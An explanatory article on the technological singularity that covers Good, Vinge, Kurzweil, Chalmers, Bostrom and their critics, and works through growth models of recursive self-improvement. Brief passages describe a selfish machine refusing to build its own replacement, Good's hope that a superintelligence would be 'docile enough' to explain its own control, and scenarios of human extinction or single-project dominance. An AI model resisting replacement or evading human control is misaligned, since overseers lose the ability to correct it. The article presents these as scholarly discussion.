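# The technological singularity: the intelligence explosion, its forecast dates, and the claim that humans would merge into a collective mind

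## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity, often just "the singularity", is a predicted point after which people can no longer foresee or direct technological change, because intelligence greater than their own is driving it. In the usual account, machines with artificial intelligence (AI) become good enough at designing machines that each generation builds a better one, and progress speeds up until humans can no longer keep pace. Writers disagree about whether this will happen, how soon, how fast, and what would become of people. Some expect people to join their minds to the machines. Accounts of the singularity often add the claim that humans would merge into one collective intelligence and stop being separate persons.

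### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology survives only in Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of game theory and computing. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial written after von Neumann's death in February 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers often present the words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, and they do not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which both men would have known. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like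 to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase in that sense.

The British statistician I. J. Good linked the idea to machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted this to happen, and began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He guessed that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones, designed by machines, would work.

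Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, made that modest question the centre of the idea and gave the idea its name. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The comparison means that nobody living before the transition can see what comes after it, and unlike the mathematical idea, it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge was partly describing a problem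 for science-fiction writers. He complained that to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, he gave the fuller statement that most later discussion goes back to. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the cause of the whole event, and he listed four ways it might come about:

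- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification", because they would raise human intelligence rather than build a separate machine mind, and he thought this was probably easier. He thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good, in Vinge's view, had foreseen the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

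Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, supported the idea with trend curves and brought it to a large readership. In *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance provides tools for the next, so progress compounds. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of its opening years. He also gave humans a larger part in the singularity than Good had, describing it as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) defined the singularity as the merger itself, writing that people would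 merge with AI when nanotechnology extends their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

### Three ideas under one name

By the mid-2000s, people arguing about "the singularity" often meant different things by it. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and one of the idea's main advocates, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

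*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change leads to faster change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's version of the singularity is the *event horizon*. It holds that human brains have so far produced all social and technological progress, and that a world with better brains will differ in kind from this one. In its strong form, it holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

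Good and Yudkowsky himself hold the *intelligence explosion* view. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until it produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

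As Yudkowsky pointed out, the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2100 the machine part of human civilisation's intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human brains. This forecast extends his growth curve past the arrival of machines that outthink people, which he expects decades earlier. The strong form of Vinge's thesis implies that nobody can make such a forecast, because after that arrival the forecaster would have to outguess minds better than his own. The strong form of the explosion thesis implies that Kurzweil's curve is too slow, because the old growth rate stops applying once research proceeds at the speed of electronics.

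Kurzweil called it hard, "although not impossible", to look past the horizon, and he thought humans could reason abstractly enough to make some meaningful statements about what lies there. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he added that people will enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up, so the horizon limits only present-day brains. His reply is partly convincing, because the strong claim about unpredictability looks overstated. Someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge did not keep to the strong claim either. After writing that he had "only analogies to point to", he described the minds of the new era in some detail, including how they would communicate.

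Any claim about what will happen to people after the singularity, such as that they will merge into one mind, is inconsistent with the view that nothing beyond that point can be foreseen. Anyone who makes such a claim has to accept that ordinary evidence and argument can count against it.

Others besides Yudkowsky have catalogued the meanings of the term. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed definitions and models that ranged from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists further meanings, including self-improving technology of any kind, the mere emergence of superintelligence, and a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation. People have since used the word more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, declared that the world was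 now in the singularity, yet he described it as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. His description fits the accelerating-change meaning but is hard to reconcile with an event horizon or an intelligence explosion.

### AGI, superintelligence and kinds of growth

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Some forecasters require it to perform at the level of an average adult and others at the level of a leading professional, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

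A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A program that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an early name for the same thing. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a mind of human quality running very fast, from a strong form that is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, because a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach one human insight. "Intelligence" in these discussions usually means a capacity to get things done. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization" of the world according to an agent's preferences, or roughly, how well the agent achieves its goals in many different settings for the resources it uses. This definition does not require consciousness, so a superintelligence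 might have no experiences.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. A present-day example would be a language model that writes part of the code for training its successor. The process could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence, or it could fade as each round yields a smaller gain than the last. Researchers now also ask which parts of the AI industry the process has to include. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between an explosion that software improvements could drive alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve both chip technology and chip production.

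A feedback loop can produce exponential or hyperbolic growth, and much confusion about the singularity comes from conflating the two. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. If a quantity doubles every ten years, it is four times as large after twenty years and about a thousand times as large after a century, but it never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit within twenty years. After nineteen years, the hyperbolic quantity has grown twentyfold, while the exponential one has not yet quadrupled. A few weeks before year twenty, the hyperbolic quantity has passed two hundred times its starting value.

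Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, has a singularity in the mathematician's sense, a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must have stopped describing the world by then. Kurzweil's singularity is not of this type. Even the "double" exponential growth he writes of, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, stays finite at every date. He says that growth rates will remain finite and will only look infinite to unenhanced humans, and in his 2024 book he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor.

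### Two claims that do not depend on each other

Two large claims recur in the literature. The first is that machine intelligence will explode, and the second is that humans will become part of a collective intelligence and lose their independent identity and agency.

Assessing the claim that humans would merge into a collective mind requires distinguishing collective intelligence, a group mind and individual agency. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems together. It is common; a surgical team has it, and each surgeon remains a separate person. A group mind would be a single subject of thought or experience made up of several formerly separate minds. Individual agency is a person's capacity to form their own goals and judgements and to act on them effectively. People could lose agency without becoming a group mind, for instance if machines made every important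 decision. So evidence that groups of people and machines solve problems well together is not in itself evidence that anyone's identity or agency is at risk.

An intelligence explosion could happen without human minds merging. Suppose that AI systems in data centres take over the design of their own successors and surpass people at everything within a few years, while nobody has an implant and no human mind is connected to another. People might then live as comfortable dependants, or they might die out. Vinge considered both benign treatment of those who stay unaltered and the physical extinction of the human race. Good's sketch also follows this pattern, with machines improving machines and human intelligence left behind.

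If many human minds can merge into one, they could also do so without an intelligence explosion. Vinge described a future in which the singularity never comes. Computer hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, because nobody manages to automate the design work that further progress needs. He separately discussed direct links between brains and computers. Surgeons in that future could still eventually use such links to connect a few hundred volunteers so closely that they share memories and make every decision as one.

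These scenarios show that neither claim entails the other, but the two may still be connected in practice. A superintelligence might invent interfaces that human engineers could not, and linked human minds might speed up AI research. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve such links. But an argument from the explosion to the loss of separate selves must also show that the machines would build the interfaces, that people would use them, and that the result would be one mind rather than many people in close contact. Kurzweil's 2024 definition obscures these steps by making merging with AI part of what "singularity" means. The singularity then brings merging by definition, which gives no reason to expect either an explosion or a merger.

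## Good's argument and its premises

The case for an intelligence explosion in Good's 1965 paper takes up only three sentences. Set out as numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
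4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 establish step 3. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained why the machine could then improve on itself. He argued that a machine that is better than people at designing machines could design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first such machine, it could therefore design one more intelligent than itself.

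Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but getting from step 3 to step 4 requires three assumptions that he did not state. The first is that designing machines is one ability among others, which a machine gains along with the rest as it becomes more intelligent. If building a better machine also requires long experiments or new factories, a more intelligent designer still has to wait for them. The second is that a better designer will produce a machine that is itself a better designer. A machine could outdo human engineers by building a superb telescope, but the telescope could not design anything, so the chain would end. The third is that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next.

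### Good's earlier versions and his proviso

Six years earlier, Good (1959) had written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, an IBM research report, that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would then occur. People would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

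In 1962, Good described a route to the explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant that science would develop far faster than any science ever had, which is a more modest claim than growth without limit.

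The 1962 essay also contains two objections that are missing from the famous passage. The first is that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that are "fantastically useful" for looking things up and translating but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Good thought the odds were against this. The second is that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one that would replace it. His answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

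Good's 1965 passage ends by saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer James Barrat noticed how often people leave out this condition when they quote the passage. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observed that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine, and relied on the machine to tell them. The argument for an explosion does not depend on the condition, since a machine that is not docile could design a successor just as well. The condition concerns whether people would benefit, and it is a weak safeguard because people would have to trust the advice of the machine they were trying to control.

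### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to name the premise they reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

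1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his version describes a much slower process than those that expect an explosion in days. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban.

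Chalmers supported the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to produce such intelligence faster. Since he measured intelligence by behaviour alone, doubts about whether such a system would be conscious do not affect the argument.

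The extension premise depends on whether the method people first use to build AI is easy to improve once it works. Reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain more exactly also yields only a more exact copy. But engineers can usually improve programs and learning algorithms soon after they first work. Chalmers expected AI to come from a method of this kind or to lead quickly to one.

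For the amplification premise he used a proof by induction, in which each machine creates a successor that surpasses it by at least a fixed margin. The proof assumes what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis is true, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could have made. Gains of 10 per cent compound to more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

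Chalmers sorted the ways an intelligence explosion could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop the loop from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles would limit the growth to abilities nobody much cares about. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would keep a possible explosion from happening.

| Obstacle | How the explosion would fail | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits in intelligence space | Humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence | It would be surprising if evolution had only just reached an upper limit |
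| Structural: failure of takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but humans cannot create it | People seem able to emulate systems such as brains and then improve on them |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each gain is smaller than the last | A 10 per cent gain should bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent |
| Correlation | Machines become better at programming but not at science or politics | Better designers could build other systems that have those abilities |
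| Manifestation: unfavourable circumstances | A disaster or a shortage of resources halts the work | Nobody can exclude disasters, but foreseeable energy supplies should last many generations of machines |
| Manifestation: motivation | People or machines choose not to build successors, or prevent others from doing so | This is the likeliest way to fail, but it is far from certain |

He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles.

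### Gains that shrink

Good's first three steps can all be true while his conclusion is false. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110. The second machine designs one that scores 115, the third designs one that scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The series never ends, and every machine in it is better than its designer, but the gains sum to 20, so no machine ever scores more than 120. Chalmers gives the same numbers as percentages, which compound to a total gain of about 21 per cent.

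Faster machines would not raise this limit. They would only approach 120 sooner.

Where the series levels off depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fraction *r* of the one before, with *r* less than 1, the total is *g*/(1 − *r*). With a first gain of 10 points, the total is 100 points if *r* is 0.9 and 1,000 points if *r* is 0.99. So diminishing returns could stop the process barely above human level or far above it.

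Shrinking gains do not always add up to a finite total. If the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, where the *n*th gain is 10 divided by *n*, the total grows without limit. But gaining 100 points takes more than 12,000 generations, which is too slow to call an explosion. An argument for an explosion therefore needs an estimate of how fast the gains change, which Good did not give.

### Bostrom's formula

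The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a way to frame that estimate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out, the formula is:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If designers put in 100 units of effort a year and each point takes 20 units, the system gains five points a year.

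The loop begins when the machine does the designing, because its growing intelligence then adds to the optimization power. If this power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, a machine twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. Growth is then hyperbolic, and on Bostrom's figures intelligence would approach infinity after eighteen months. In the example with halving gains, with every generation recalcitrance more than doubles but the machines' intelligence rises by at most 10 per cent, so progress slows towards zero.

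The formula is hard to dispute because it follows from the definitions of its two terms, but people disagree about how those two quantities would behave. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly refine the first computer emulation of a brain, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Present systems might be only one software insight away from superintelligence, or progress might accelerate sharply once a system's general reasoning is good enough to direct its own improvement. Thorstad found the first three reasons plausible, but saw no reason to think that such improvements would continue long enough to produce an explosion. He thought the other two only restated the hope of an explosion without giving evidence.

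To support falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months while people apply roughly constant effort to improving it, and he suggested that computing had roughly followed this pattern. If constant effort produces ever larger absolute gains, each unit of gain must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant, because chip makers kept up the doubling only by greatly increasing their research. He added that the number of transistors on a chip is a poor measure of intelligence. His correction seems right, and it removes the historical support for the hyperbolic version. It does not show whether effort would outpace difficulty once machines supply the effort, since a company that owns one capable machine researcher could run many copies of it.

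### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level of it. He denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He argues that a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is possible. How much evidence is needed depends on the version of the claim. Chalmers allows decades for each step and does not commit himself to hyperbolic growth, so he needs less evidence than Bostrom, who thinks it highly likely that the whole process will take at most months or years. But Chalmers still expects a machine as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough to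 make that probable.

Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. Better researchers would still face this difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, and even a slight fall in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. Defenders of an explosion can reply that better researchers still find more ideas, and that growth continues if research effort increases faster than the difficulty does. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include falling research productivity. An explosion therefore remains possible under his objection, but it depends on how fast research effort grows relative to the difficulty, which neither Good nor Chalmers measured.

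Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Machines that design chips in seconds would still have to wait for someone to mine the materials and build the factories. Thorstad adds that resources are finite and that physical law limits how small a transistor can be. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects advanced machines to find further ways of exploiting energy. He also sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. These answers make a permanent stop near the human level look unlikely, but they do less to show that growth would be fast, because progress towards a distant limit can still be slow.

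Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. In 2024, he wrote that he knew of no plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially.

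Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. The Elo rating used for chess and Go is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already written that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad's figures are therefore not enough to show that intelligence grows slowly, but they do show that defenders who speak of a "10 per cent increase" need to specify which measure is increasing.

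Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is more damaging. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human, writing that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to have led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design in this example, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the machines Turing designed would need design ability of their own, and it is not obvious that they had any. The thesis could still be true of later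 machines, but the example gives almost no support for the claim that it holds over the many generations Chalmers's argument needs.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Thorstad did not challenge the idea of general intelligence, but François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, did in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted Chollet's arguments at length and answered them point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the same year.

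Chollet claimed that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In the actual world, some methods work across far more situations than others. He compared several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased, each more general than the one before. One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which works perfectly for one particular coin and badly for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, updates its prediction after each toss. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability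 of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon does about as well as the fixed method on that method's best coin, and it adapts to other coins. But if the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of about one-third for heads, whereas a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss.

This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but it does not establish that intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. The coin example only ranks the predictors. It shows that a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule but not by what factor, so it gives no meaning to "twice as intelligent".

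Chalmers had tried to avoid this difficulty by removing the word "intelligence" from his argument. He wrote that he needs only an ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and an ability H that people care about and that increases when G becomes high enough. If better programmers make still better programmers, and enough skill at programming brings skill at reasoning, both skills will explode. This version doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, but it still requires a scale for G on which ratios make sense, and evidence that G and H rise together in machines as well as in people.

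Chollet's other main complaint was that the idea of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow apart from its surroundings. He pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human culture and never develop human abilities. MIRI replied that children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them, and an engineer might still design a mind that could. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch by playing itself. Within three days it played far better than any human, although human masters draw on a vast store of past games. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge. But Go has fixed and known rules, so a computer can play itself as often as its processors allow, while finding out whether a new material conducts electricity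 usually means waiting for a test.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that people who change history rarely do so by intelligence alone. But he disagreed about scientific progress, which he thought had been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make the next. For example, physics yields better computers, which then help with physics. He expected better tools and understanding to continue the acceleration, without anyone having to simulate a population of geniuses. His view is compatible with Thorstad's pond analogy, since total progress can speed up while each discovery takes more work, as long as the effort grows fast enough.

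Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. Good wrote as if a machine's ability to design came from its intelligence. If much of that ability is techne, the machine also needs tools made by people and companies, and it is harder to see how one machine could get ahead of everyone else.

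### Whether one system could pull ahead alone

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both took seriously the prospect of machines transforming the world, but they disagreed about whether a single system would improve itself until nobody could catch up, or the change would spread through the economy as earlier technologies had.

Hanson made his case with a parable, *Fund UberTool?*, in which the reader is a venture capitalist looking at a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, sell perhaps a few minor patents, and keep the main advances for its own tool developers. Hanson observed that such bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually end quickly. He wrote that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change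 the growth rate of the world economy substantially. An investor should therefore doubt that one company has found the next, and Hanson thought people should doubt the same claim about one AI project.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to redesign itself differs from any company because it could improve the thing that does the designing. Better tools help UberTool's engineers but don't change their brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later restated Good's argument in economic terms, asking what returns a mind would get from reinvesting its cognitive work in improving its own cognition. He rightly treated local and distributed explosions as a separate topic, since high returns could produce an explosion shared among thousands of firms. For a local explosion, a single firm would also have to keep its advances secret and manage without most of what the others know.

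How far ahead one project gets depends heavily on the speed of growth. If two projects follow the same exponential path six months apart, and capability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19 per cent ahead. If capability doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable. This is why Bostrom, who expected a fast or moderate takeoff, thought a single project would probably come to dominate the world. Thorstad, who expects slower growth, points out that it would give competitors more time to challenge the leader. Hanson's historical record supports the slower and more widely shared outcome, though three cases are few to generalise from, and none involved a designer that could rewrite itself.

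Good suggested in 1962 that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He wrote that if they communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict.

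## The mathematics of a self-improving loop

Bostrom's formula names the two quantities that decide whether a self-improving loop speeds up, but it leaves open how they change as machines improve. Modellers fill that gap with a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity is changing at each moment. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems and *dA/dt* the speed at which it rises. The most common model is:

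*dA/dt = kA^r*

The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* is an exponent here, not the fraction it was in the example of shrinking gains. Doubling capability multiplies the speed of improvement by *2^r*. If *r* is 1, the speed also doubles, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. If *r* is above 1, that rate rises with capability, and growth is hyperbolic.

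Starting from *A* = 1 with *k* = 1, the equation gives these values:

| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At time 1 the highest figure is less than a quarter above the lowest, so early data would make it hard to tell the three cases apart. By time 4 the highest is about 165 times the lowest. With *r* = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 time units and each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into five time units.

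The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for any exponent slightly above 1. If *r* is (*n* + 1)/*n*, and *A* and *k* start at 1 as before, capability at time *t* is (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite at time *n*. The singularity moves further into the future as *r* approaches 1, but it still occurs for any *r* above 1. If the time unit is a year, capability becomes infinite in five years when *r* = 1.2 and in a hundred years when *r* = 1.01, so an exponent above 1 can still put the singularity beyond the lifetimes of almost everyone now alive.

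Economists call *r* an elasticity, here the percentage increase in the speed of improvement that a 1 per cent increase in capability causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the acceleration of AI progress as self-sustaining if this elasticity is above 1 while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much narrower meaning than Good's.

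In their model the elasticity is a sum over several feedback loops, and the strength of each loop is the product of its links. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research on algorithms by 1.2 per cent. This loop contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If building directly on existing algorithms contributes another 0.3, the total is 0.9 and the growth rate falls.

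Growth with an elasticity below 1 never stops, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as "fizzling out". With *r* = 0.8, capability still passes 1,000 at about time 15. Because capability under the power law rises without limit, the law cannot reproduce the machines whose gains halve each time and whose scores never exceed 120. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a by-product of the simple equation, since more flexible equations easily produce growth that levels off.

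The elasticity can also change as AI improves. A program that uses half of its chips' capacity can double its efficiency only once. If AI systems are mainly good at finding savings like this, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

### When AI does the research

Several recent models derive *r* from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He treated technology as a stock of ideas, *A*, to which a number of researchers, *L*, keep adding:

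*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

The factor *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers yields only 62 per cent more new ideas. The exponent *β*, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same researchers increase the stock of ideas at only half the former percentage rate once that stock has quadrupled.

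With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth, which technology itself had made possible.

If AI systems can do the research, better technology enlarges the workforce much more directly. Modellers let *A* stand for the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and assume that AI can do research as well as people can. AI labour is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. A data centre that runs 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

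*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

If computing power stays constant, this is the original power law with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so *r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 62 per cent, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas then cuts it by 29 per cent. The net rise is 15 per cent, so growth accelerates. If *λ* is only 0.3, with the same *β*, *r* is 0.8 and growth slows.

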